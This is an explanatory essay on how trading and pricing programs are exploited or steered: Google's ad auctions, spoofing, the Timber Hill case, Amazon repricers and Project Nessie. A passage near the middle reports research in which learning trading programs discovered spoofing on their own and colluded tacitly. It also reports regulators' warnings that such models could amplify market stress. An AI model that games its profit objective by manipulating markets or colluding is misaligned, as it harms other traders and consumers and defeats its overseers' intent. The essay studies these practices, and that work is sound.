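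In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the exchange can't raise the price after seeing the bids. The advertiser has to guess how much to bid, so buying software estimates the lowest bid likely to win, a practice the industry calls *bid shading*. Overture's cycles did not return in the same form, because the bids are sealed and each auction ends in a fraction of a second. But the software learns from the exchange's reports of which bids won and at what price. An exchange that reported a winning price of $3 when it was really $2 could teach losing bidders to offer more next time.

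### Google's use of other parties' bids

Several lawsuits accuse Google of using its position at every stage of the market to profit from what it knew about bids. One practice, known as Last Look, exploited header bidding, in which a publisher first collected bids from other exchanges. The publisher passed the best one to Google's ad server, where it became the price that Google's exchange, AdX, had to beat. If that bid was $2, an AdX advertiser willing to pay $3 could win for just over $2, and the other exchange could not raise its bid. Google had by then given up a privilege called First Look, but its second-price auction preserved much of the advantage, according to AdExchanger's *Thanks to the DOJ we now know what Google really thought*.

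*Project Bernanke* used the past bids of Google Ads customers. Google Ads normally sent its two highest bids to AdX, and if no outside bid came between them, the lower one set the price. According to an example in a US government complaint, reposted in HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees to keep more high value impressions*, Google Ads raised the higher bid from $0.95 to $1.20 per thousand views and cut the lower one from $0.83 to $0.48. If no other buying tool took part, the publisher received $0.48 instead of $0.83.

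Google allegedly kept the difference and spent it on auctions where it faced competition. If a rival tool bid $1.10 in the same example, it would normally beat the advertiser's $0.95 bid. By raising that bid to $1.20, Google Ads would win and owe the publisher $1.10, and it could cover the amount above $0.95 with money saved elsewhere. The scheme worked because the second-highest bid set the publisher's price and Google often supplied both bids. A publisher with a minimum price of $0.80 would have lost only three cents in the uncontested auction. But publishers could not see the range of bids, as AdExchanger's *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* notes, so they had little basis for choosing a minimum.

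Google disputes this account. The program became public in 2021 through a case brought by Texas and other states. In that case, Google described the information it used as "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools". PYMNTS's *Google’s “Project Bernanke,” Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads, Revealed* also reported Google's claim that the states had a "deep misunderstanding" of the market. A spokesperson later said the allegations misrepresented the company's technology, according to Search Engine Land's *Marketers not surprised by Google's Project Bernanke*. Part of this defense is reasonable, since any buying tool would study its customers' past bids to bid better, but other buying tools did not belong to a company that also ran the exchange and the publisher's ad server.

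OpenX (2025), a rival exchange that is suing Google, also objects to a program called *Project Poirot*, which lowered DV360's bids on exchanges that appeared to depart from second-price rules. This is sensible for an advertiser, because bidding full value is a mistake when the winner pays its own bid. But OpenX alleges that Google's real aim was to protect AdX from header bidding. As evidence, it argues that Poirot did not lower bids on AdX, even though AdX practiced *reserve price optimization*, which adjusts minimum prices and can make truthful bidding unsafe in a second-price auction.

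### The rulings and remedies of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad exchanges and publisher ad servers. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026) lists First Look and Last Look among the policies that the judge found had disadvantaged competitors. Because the ruling was about monopoly, it does not generally ban exchanges from using what they learn about their bidders, and a small exchange that did the same might face no antitrust case.

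The government asked the court to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that makes the ad server's final choice of ad. It also wanted the power to force a sale of the rest of the ad server if competition did not recover. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected all three requests and accepted most of the proposed rules for Google's conduct, with changes (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She gave the two sides 30 days to draft a final judgment together.

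One of the new rules requires Google to connect both AdX and its ad server to a common protocol, Prebid, which the Department of Justice (2026) describes as an open-source industry standard for real-time bidding. AdX must also submit live bids to competing ad servers. The order prohibits Google from favoring its own products when it bids, and Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work. Disclosure should help bidders choose a policy, though it gives outsiders less to check than the code itself would have.

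Montoya doubts that the rules will hold. The plaintiffs presented evidence that Google had invented a new tactic whenever it dropped an old one, and the government had wanted to police a long list of possible tactics. According to Rijo, these included delayed messages, altered data, changes to algorithms and limits on the number of bids. The obligations last six years, though Montoya says the plaintiffs wanted 15. The data-sharing and interoperability orders do not cover DV360. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance.

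Publishers are also seeking compensation in New York. At the end of September 2026, Judge Kevin Castel allowed claims worth more than $3.2 billion to go to jury trials, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). A class of about 5,000 publishers can seek about $1.7 billion, USA Today's owner about $900 million and the Daily Mail's owner about $600 million. Castel dismissed claims by some publishers who had used a different ad-buying tool, and Google said it would contest the rest in court. In late October the publishers opposed Google's attempt to pause a scheduled trial, arguing that its appeal would not disrupt their cases, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

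## Share traders who learned how a rival's program reacts, from 2007

Two Norwegian day traders learned to predict a large firm's program by trading with it. Unlike Google, which could study other companies' bids because it ran the auctions, they had no special access. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American broker Interactive Brokers, and worked as a *market maker*, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices.

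Market makers usually raise their prices after someone buys from them and lower them after someone sells, because the other side may know something they don't. Timber Hill's program did this after every trade in certain thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange, no matter how few shares were traded. Two traders who did not know each other each discovered this. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," one of them, Svend Egil Larsen, told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

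### Three phases of trading with Timber Hill

Norway's Supreme Court divides the method into three phases in its judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). The prices and quantities below are illustrative. Suppose the program offers to buy a share at NOK 100 and sell one at NOK 101, and moves both prices by NOK 0.50 after each trade.

1. The trader buys 2,000 shares at 101. The program now buys at 100.50 and sells at 101.50.
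2. The trader makes five purchases of 100 shares each, at 101.50, 102, 102.50, 103 and 103.50. After the last one, the program offers to buy at 103.
3. The trader sells all 2,500 shares back to the program. Its prices fall after each sale, so the trader gets 103 for the first 1,000 shares, 102.50 for the next 1,000 and 102 for the last 500.

The shares cost NOK 253,250 and sell for NOK 256,500, a gain of NOK 3,250 before fees. The method works because a purchase of 100 shares moves the price as much as a purchase of 2,000. If the price moved in proportion to the size of the trade, the five small purchases would raise it by only 0.125 in total. The program would then offer to buy at 100.625, and the trader would lose money.

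The traders also used the method in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back. They often had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else's trades disturbed the pattern, and they sometimes lost money.

Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances of market manipulation between November 2007 and March 2008, and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. They made gross gains of NOK 243,000 and NOK 156,442 respectively, or between NOK 5,000 and NOK 6,000 per charged instance. The exchange's surveillance system had raised several alarms, and on March 14, 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

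### The 3–2 acquittal

In 2010 a trial court gave the men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated part of their gains. An appeals court acquitted them in 2011, and the prosecutors appealed. On May 2, 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the law, which prohibited trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. Ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, but these traders had created the swings themselves. The artificial prices were brief, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that the same rule could cover a price that lasted one second.

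The majority acquitted the men under an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that a statute's wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. For example, an investor who splits a big order into small ones to hide its size also gives a misleading signal, but nobody treats this as a crime.

The majority applied the exception for several reasons. Expert witnesses said the market generally accepted such trading. The men had traded openly and given no false information, and their trading was too small to do the market much harm. Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices so crudely, which removed an inefficiency. A firm might also reasonably choose a cheap program and accept some losses to people who work out how the program reacts, and the majority hesitated to make those people criminals. The majority still described its conclusion as doubtful.

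The minority saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price only to profit from it. It rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader, because a person who traded like this program would soon notice the losses and stop, while a faulty program continues until someone responsible for it finds the fault. This had let the men distort prices for months. The minority thought they should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator and asked whether they could keep using it.

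### How well the two arguments hold up

The majority's argument about efficiency is weaker than it looks. A trader who buys an underpriced share moves its price closer to what the share is worth, but the Norwegian traders moved prices away from their earlier level and then let them return. The market benefited only because Timber Hill eventually changed its program, and a telephone call to the company might have prompted that change sooner.

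The point about openness also has limits. The experts thought a rational observer would see through the pattern, but the judge who wrote for the majority noted that this took a trained eye, partly because other traders could not tell that one person was making all the purchases. Her argument about size would not apply to a firm that automated the method and used it on hundreds of shares.

The minority was right that the program could not correct itself, which explains why such an exploit lasts so long. That does not settle who should bear the losses, because Timber Hill could correct the program. The firm had a record of every trade and an obvious reason to look for losses. Leaving the losses with the firm gave it a reason to fix the program, whereas a conviction would have protected a careless developer.

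Harm to others is a better argument for the minority. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares affected the bank's derivatives. DnB had not written the faulty program and could not repair it. The court had no proof that anyone except Timber Hill lost money, although the minority pointed out that such losses would be hard to prove.

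The public sided with the traders. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, which reproduces a *Financial Times* report, says the trading community had come to see them as Robin Hood figures. Larsen's lawyer was disappointed that the court had not clarified the rules on manipulation. A later American prosecution over baited trading bots on a blockchain raised similar questions.

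### A British trader who baited quote-following programs

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reached the opposite result in a case involving a similar weakness. According to its *Final Notice* (2017), Paul Walter, a bond trader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, knew that some competitors used programs that followed the best price on a trading platform. On July 3, 2014, he wanted to sell Dutch government bonds, and the best offer to buy was €143.170 per €100 of face value. He offered to buy €2 million of the bonds at €143.202. Within milliseconds, a competitor raised its offer from €143.167 to €143.199. Walter sold it €5 million of bonds at that price and then cancelled his offer, earning about €1,500 more than he would have at €143.170.

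He did this 12 times in six weeks, making a total profit of €22,000 for the bank's trading book, and the FCA fined him £60,090. It found that he had been negligent but had not intended to commit market abuse. His case differs from the Norwegian one mainly because Walter offered to buy when he wanted to sell, while the Norwegians' purchases really took place. But his offers carried some risk, since other traders accepted two of them. He also faced a civil fine, which is easier to justify than a criminal conviction.

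The platform's rules made trading easier, but they also helped create the weakness by making dealers more predictable. From July 1, 2014, official dealers in Dutch bonds could meet a duty to quote prices by quoting on this platform. Some did so with programs that followed other traders' quotes. Walter's first abusive trade came on July 2.

### Spoofing

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and a program can do it thousands of times a day. The best-documented case involves Michael Coscia, an American futures trader. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes two programs he commissioned in 2011. Their designer testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy", which the designer took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms.

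In one round, Coscia wanted to sell five copper contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. His program placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand seem to be rising, and another trader bought the five contracts at his price. The program then did the reverse, placing a small order to buy at 32750 and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, the small order went through, and the program cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on each of five contracts.

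Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning $1.4 million. Some of the most sophisticated firms in the business lost money. A witness from Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, one from Teza Technologies said it lost $10,000 in an hour, and one from XTX Markets said it probably lost an amount in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

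Congress had banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Coscia argued that this was too vague, because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The Seventh Circuit replied that the law concerns what a trader intends when placing an order, so an order that the trader will cancel only if conditions change is legal.

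The court inferred Coscia's intent from the design of his programs and their results. The programs cancelled the large orders when a set number of milliseconds had passed, when another trader began to accept them, or when the small order was complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence. He had already paid $3.1 million in fines to American and British regulators, according to Herrick's *First Appellate Decision Involving Federal Anti-Spoofing Provision Sends Clear Message*.

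The ban would not have covered the Timber Hill trades, because the Norwegians did not cancel their orders. Their method is closer to what Credit Suisse called *momentum ignition*, in which a trader takes a position, provokes others into moving the price and then sells. Themis Trading's *“Exploratory Trading” and Momentum Ignition* (2012) quotes that definition and applies it to a rather different practice, in which traders place small orders to gather information.

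### Small orders that test the market

In *Exploratory Trading*, Clark-Joseph (2012) studied that practice using six weeks of regulators' records from 2010, which showed which account sent each order for a popular futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Thirty high-frequency traders took part in 46.7% of the trading. Eight of them made money overall on the trades they initiated but lost money on their smallest orders, those for 20 contracts or fewer. Each lost an average of $7,150 a day on these orders, about 7% of its daily profit.

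Clark-Joseph argues that traders placed the small orders to get information. Public data often show whether the next orders will be to buy or to sell, but not whether other traders will quickly replace the offers that those orders use up. If they do, the price stays where it is, but if they don't, the price moves, and someone who bought just before a wave of buying can sell at a profit. A trader can find out by placing a small order and watching what happens.

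A simple version of the model shows when this is worthwhile. Let u be the probability that others will not replace the offers, v the probability of a predictable wave of orders, N the largest number of contracts the trader can buy or sell, and α the cost of trading one contract. The price moves by one step if a wave arrives and others don't replace the offers, and α is measured in the same steps. Trading ahead of every wave earns u − α per contract on average, which is a loss if α is greater than u. A one-contract test also costs α on average, but it allows the trader to act only when the price will move. The test pays for itself if

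u × v × N × (1 − α) > α

With u = 0.3, v = 0.5, N = 20 and α = 0.6, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the test earns twice what it costs.

The data support the central prediction. The market's response to a trader's small order helped explain that trader's profits on later, larger orders, but explained little or nothing about other traders' profits. Trading was anonymous, so only the sender knew which orders were tests.

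The size of the benefit is less certain. Using his simplest measure, Clark-Joseph could account for extra profits equal to a third of the losses on one-contract orders, but only about 5% of the losses on orders for up to 20 contracts. He argues that this measure misses much of the benefit, because a test also helps a trader avoid bad trades, and avoided trades leave no record. The traders were learning how the market as a whole responded and, unlike the Norwegians, did not need to identify any particular opponent's program.

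### Anticipating a pension fund's next purchase

Large investors such as pension funds predictably split an order for millions of dollars' worth of shares into many small purchases to avoid pushing up the price. Anyone who recognizes the pattern early can buy before the investor has finished.

*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) matches the records of four institutional investors with the trades of ten high-frequency firms in leading Swedish shares from 2011 to 2013. The institutions' 5,136 large orders averaged $2.2 million and 156 trades each. When an institution bought, the high-frequency firms at first sold, as market makers would. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched to buying alongside it. In comparable periods without a large order, the researchers found the early selling but not the later buying.

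When the fast firms' trading alongside an order was one standard deviation higher, the order cost the institution $4,480 more, about 0.2% of an average order. The fast firms' gross profit was only $850 higher, so most of the added cost did not go to them. The institutions seemed to notice, since their share of trading fell by about half after the fast firms changed sides.

Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the fast firms caused the higher costs. The orders those firms joined tended to be based on good information, and prices would have moved to reflect what the institution knew even without them. Human brokers also took advantage of large orders long before computers did, perhaps more often. And if competition forces the fast firms to offer better prices early on, small investors may gain part of what large ones lose.

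### What rules and redesigns have achieved

Enforcement of the spoofing ban has gone beyond a few convictions. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in precious metals and US government bonds. Such cases show that investigators can identify decoy orders when they have complete trading records, but not how much spoofing goes undetected.

In Europe, the securities laws known as MiFID II have since January 2018 required firms to test their trading algorithms before using them and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges must provide testing facilities, be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, and limit how many unfilled orders a member sends for each trade.

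In May 2022, such controls prevented a much larger accident at Citigroup in London but still let through part of a mistaken order. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

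They offer less protection against exploitation. Timber Hill's program did not malfunction and might well have passed a test for disorderly trading, especially one on recorded prices, in which no opponent reacts to the program. MiFID II also requires some firms that make markets with algorithms to quote prices for much of the day. This helps other traders, but it can make the firms predictable in the way that Walter exploited.

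Charging for messages makes cancelled orders and tests more expensive. Canada's market regulator introduced such a fee on April 1, 2012. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) found that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell by about 20%. Large orders then moved prices less, which benefited large investors, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so small investors paid somewhat more.

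*Speed bumps* delay orders by a fraction of a second. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds so that it can update certain resting orders before a faster trader takes advantage of an old price. Their effect depends on the design. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most orders by one to three milliseconds, but not certain orders from market makers, who could use the time to withdraw their offers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that this raised trading costs across the Canadian market. Delays this short would not have interrupted the Norwegians, who needed several minutes.

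In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a more thorough change called *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then complete all the matching trades at a single price. Being a microsecond faster would no longer give a trader an advantage.

Their evidence came from two investments that follow the S&P 500. When the price of one changed, a fast trader could buy or sell the other before its price caught up. Between 2005 and 2011, competition to trade faster cut the typical duration of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each hardly changed.

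A later study of the London Stock Exchange, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022), found about one such race per minute in each leading share. The races accounted for about a fifth of trading, and the researchers estimated that eliminating them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. That figure estimates what the present system costs, and batch auctions might not save the full amount. Exchanges have been slow to try these auctions for ordinary trading, and in March 2020 Taiwan's exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading.

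Batch auctions would also make spoofing harder, because traders could not see one another's orders while the exchange was collecting them. A decoy order would have to stay in place through an auction before others could react to it, and it might be filled. But an auction every tenth of a second would not stop someone from raising a program's price over several minutes. Timber Hill's simpler remedy was to make its prices depend on how many shares it had traded.

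### Programs that learn to manipulate

Coscia had to tell a programmer what he wanted, but a program that learns by trial and error might find the same method without instructions. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program to recognize spoofing in a simulated stock market, using a trader written to spoof as the example. Byrd then replaced that trader with a program that learned to maximize profit, and it discovered spoofing by itself. When Byrd used the recognizer's judgments to reduce the trading program's rewards, it stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

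Programs that learn from other traders' orders can be exploited too. In Wang and Wellman's simulations (*Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, 2017), traders who estimated prices from the visible orders made the market more efficient, but a spoofer could mislead them with decoy orders. Traders who ignored the visible orders were safe from decoys but gave up useful information.

Learning programs may also come to cooperate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several trading programs that learned separately and could not communicate. The programs came to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. They colluded at the expense of other traders and did not exploit one another.

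The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies and so amplify price movements. It also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Both warnings describe possibilities, whereas in each documented case above, people understood the weakness they were using.

The spoofing ban fits those cases better than it fits a learning program. Coscia's programmer could testify about the instructions he was given, but a firm that only told a program to maximize profit may never have intended to cancel a particular order. Europe's current market abuse rules, in force since 2016, prohibit orders that send misleading signals, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A regulator can therefore act on what a program did, but must still distinguish decoys from the many orders traders cancel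 for ordinary reasons.

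## Retail pricing programs that steer their rivals, from 2011

Many online sellers use a program called a *repricer* to adjust their prices in response to their rivals' prices. In April 2011, two repricers on Amazon pushed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, watched the price climb and worked out each program's pricing rule in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

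Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price of bordeebook's copy rose about 27% a day, from roughly $2.2 million to $23,698,655.93 in ten rounds. At that rate, a copy listed at $135 would have reached the same price in only 51 days. On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's.

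Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin over profnath's price because it planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. The spiral was an accident, because neither seller had planned around the other's rule and neither gained from a price that nobody would pay.

If bordeebook filled its orders automatically, profnath could have exploited this by ordering the book from bordeebook, then raising its own price before bordeebook bought profnath's copy to fill the order. Eisen and others started thinking about how to profit from the prices, which they could predict to five digits.

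### Price resets on Amazon

Amazon lists all offers of the same product on one page, and most purchases go to the offer in the *Buy Box*, which is usually one of the cheapest. Many repricing programs therefore undercut the lowest rival by a small amount, down to a minimum the seller chooses. Such simple rules can do well. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018), van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues had eight teams' algorithms compete in 5,000 simulations. An 11-line program that mostly copied the lowest price proved very hard to beat.

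When both sellers use undercutting programs, however, they ruin each other's profits. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item, and each one's program undercuts the other by $1, down to a minimum of $10. Prices soon reach that minimum and neither seller earns anything. One seller then switches to a *reset* rule, which also undercuts by $1 but returns to $20 whenever it would otherwise go below $12. The other program follows it up to $19. The two then undercut each other until the other program reaches $11, and the reset seller returns to $20.

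If the sellers take turns and the cheaper one makes a sale after each price change, a full cycle has ten sales at an average of $14.60. The seller that resets its price earns $20 in total, and the undercutter earns $26. The reset is profitable only because it steers the rival's program. If the rival stayed at $11, the seller that reset its price would only lose sales. The rival gains more than the seller that steers it. Customers pay for both gains, so the effect is the same as collusion even though the sellers have made no agreement.

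The economist Leon Musolff measured the practice in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, using records from a company that reprices for Amazon sellers. The records included more than 1.3 billion notices of price changes between August 2018 and March 2020. Musolff compared the same offers before and after their sellers turned on a repricer, adjusting for general changes over time. The sellers' own prices fell by 16.93% and market prices by 9.67%.

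Turning on resets had the opposite effect. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, it eventually raised competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. The increase was gradual. In Musolff's detailed results, the Buy Box price was about 3% higher after 30 days and 8% higher after 90.

The repricing company's system was sometimes too overloaded to carry out scheduled resets. Competitors' prices were 1.2% higher on days when the reset happened than on days when the system missed it, and the Buy Box price was 1.9% higher. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that sellers turned on resets just when they expected prices to recover anyway.

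A seller that resets loses some sales while its price is high, so sellers with daily cycles almost always reset at night, when few people shop. Repricing companies sell resetting as a feature. One offers a "Smart Price Reset" that raises the price when sales are usually lowest, and another offers a "Yo-Yo" rule that can, for example, charge the maximum for 20 minutes in every three hours.

The effect is weaker in markets with more sellers. If two programs both undercut the lowest price, they keep undercutting each other even after a third seller raises its price. Musolff also found that price cycles were still fairly rare. The study's model predicts that they could spread and that the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price, but only if sellers keep choosing from the same set of pricing rules.

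### Gaining from a rival that reprices more slowly

A seller can also influence a rival by reacting faster. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) compares several ways of setting prices, using an example in which a firm sells 1 − 0.75p + 0.5q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. Supplying the units costs nothing.

| How the firms set prices | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
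|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fast firm makes its best response to each price | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Fast firm commits to a rule with target prices | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Both collude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the fast firm simply makes its best response, the slow firm knows its rival will answer a price cut before the cut wins many customers. The slow firm therefore keeps its price higher, and the fast firm undercuts it and earns more.

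The fast firm does much better by committing to a rule that rewards the slow firm for charging one particular price. The fast firm's program charges 1.93 if the slow firm charges 2.15. If the slow firm charges any other price p, the program charges (2 + p)/3, which is the fast firm's best response. The slow firm's best alternative is to charge 1.14, in which case the program charges 1.05 and the slow firm earns a profit of 0.76. The slow firm earns the same profit at 2.15, so it has no reason to choose the alternative.

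Committing to a single price would earn the fast firm only 0.76. The larger gain requires committing to a whole set of responses. The figures in the table also assume that the program reacts instantly and that the commitment lasts. The slow firm is no worse off than under ordinary competition, so most of the fast firm's extra profit comes from customers. But it earns much less than the 1.00 it would get from collusion, which is why Brown and MacKay call the outcome coercive.

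The slow firm can learn to charge more without understanding the fast firm's rule. In some of Brown and MacKay's simulations, it sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price toward whatever has been earning more. Whenever it tries a lower price, the fast firm quickly lowers its own, so the cut seems to attract few customers.

Evidence from real shops supports part of this theory. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), by the same economists, uses hourly prices for allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the five, which the study does not identify, could change prices within the hour. One changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sundays. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

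The price gap alone is weak evidence, because shops differ in many ways besides speed. The timing of price changes is stronger evidence. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual. Using a model fitted to the data, Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and reduced the benefit to consumers by 4%. The data do not show whether any retailer used a rule with target prices like the one in the 2025 example.

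Sellers can easily buy faster repricing. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown noted that in March 2021 Repricer.com charged sellers $79 a month for hourly repricing and $249 a month to react within 90 seconds.

### Learning a rival's program by experiment

To steer a rival's program, a seller first has to learn how it responds. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, point out that this can take very little time. If the program responds only to the seller's current price, the seller can charge each possible price once and record the response. Three possible prices allow 27 programs, but three trials are enough to tell which one the rival uses. If the rival reacts within 90 seconds, a seller could test 20 prices in half an hour.

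A program that also considers stock levels, the time of day or past prices would take longer to learn. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) reports that commercial products range from fixed rules to self-learning systems. But when Bramante tested a custom-built repricer against commercial ones in an online marketplace, the commercial ones were often less sophisticated than expected.

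In Lamba and Zhuk's model, this knowledge leads to high prices for everyone. Suppose two sellers can each charge a low or a high price, and one always charges the low price. The other chooses a program that matches its rival's price, so at first both charge the low price. When the first seller can next revise its program, its best choice is to match as well and to start with the high price. Both programs then keep the price high, and neither seller can gain by undercutting, because the other would match the cut almost immediately.

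Lamba and Zhuk proved that with more than two possible prices, both sellers still earn more than under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns at least close to its share of a monopoly's profit. Their main proofs assume two sellers and leave out price cycles like those Musolff observed. They also cite a study of German gas stations, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. That finding is consistent with the model but doesn't show how the stations' programs kept prices up.

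### High prices without threats

The matching program contains an implicit threat to answer any price cut with another. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can stay high even if neither seller makes a threat. In its model, one seller, the learner, uses a *no-regret algorithm*, a learning rule whose average payoff ends up nearly as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. The other seller, the optimizer, plans around the learner.

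Suppose an item costs nothing to supply, and one customer a day will pay up to $100 for it and always takes the cheaper offer. Sellers charge whole dollars. Each day, the optimizer has a 60% chance of charging $40 and a 40% chance of charging $100, whatever the learner does.

The learner can charge $39 and sell every day, or charge $99 and sell only when the optimizer charges $100. The higher price earns it an average of 0.4 × $99 = $39.60 a day, slightly more than $39, so a no-regret learner ends up charging $99 almost every day. The optimizer sells at $40 on the other days and averages 0.6 × $40 = $24. Customers pay an average of $63.60, while ordinary competition would bring the price down to about a dollar.

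The optimizer's prices never depend on what the learner does, so the optimizer cannot punish it for undercutting. Its prices make high prices the learner's best choice. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a similar result for any no-regret learner, as long as the optimizer earns at least what it would by pricing at random. The minimum prices that the proofs guarantee are low, but numerical tests suggest that customers would pay at least 74% of the monopoly price.

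In the simplest version of the model, two sellers that both use common no-regret algorithms reach competitive prices. Prices are high when one seller, the optimizer, sets its prices by anticipating how the other, the learner, will respond. In other games, an optimizer can profit at the learner's expense, but here both earn more, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe the optimizer as "implicitly cooperating" with the learner.

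The buyer and seller of the machine part were dividing a fixed $40, so anything the buyer's program gained by planning ahead came from the seller or from lost trade. Two competing retailers, however, can both gain by charging their customers more. When that happens, the retailer being steered has little reason to fix its program, whereas Timber Hill changed its program because the program was losing money.

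### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon for monopolization in 2023, alleges that the company deliberately steered rivals with a secret algorithm called *Project Nessie*. The algorithm allegedly picked out products where Amazon predicted that other online stores would follow its price increases. For example, if a rival's program matched Amazon's prices, Amazon could raise an item from $20 to $22, wait for the rival to do the same, and keep the higher price without losing customers. The FTC says Amazon gained more than a billion dollars this way, according to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*.

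Amazon replied that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had not identified any harm to consumers. It has also said that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the project years ago because it didn't work as intended. The FTC's and Amazon's accounts overlap, since a program that ends a price war also raises prices. They differ mainly on whether the higher prices were just a return to a sustainable level.

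In March 2025 the judge in the Amazon case permanently dismissed claims that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had brought under their consumer laws. He found nothing "unconscionable" about a project that matched rivals' price increases and nothing deceptive about keeping it secret, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. The FTC's case continued, and in July 2026 the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as privileged, according to Law360. The trial has moved from October 2026 to March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

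### What pricing-algorithm laws cover

American law against price fixing requires an agreement between competitors, and predicting a rival's response is not an agreement. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that pricing algorithms can therefore harm consumers without any collusion that the law could punish. The FTC's case against Amazon relies instead on other rules, including those against monopolies, but few retailers are large enough for the monopoly rules to apply.

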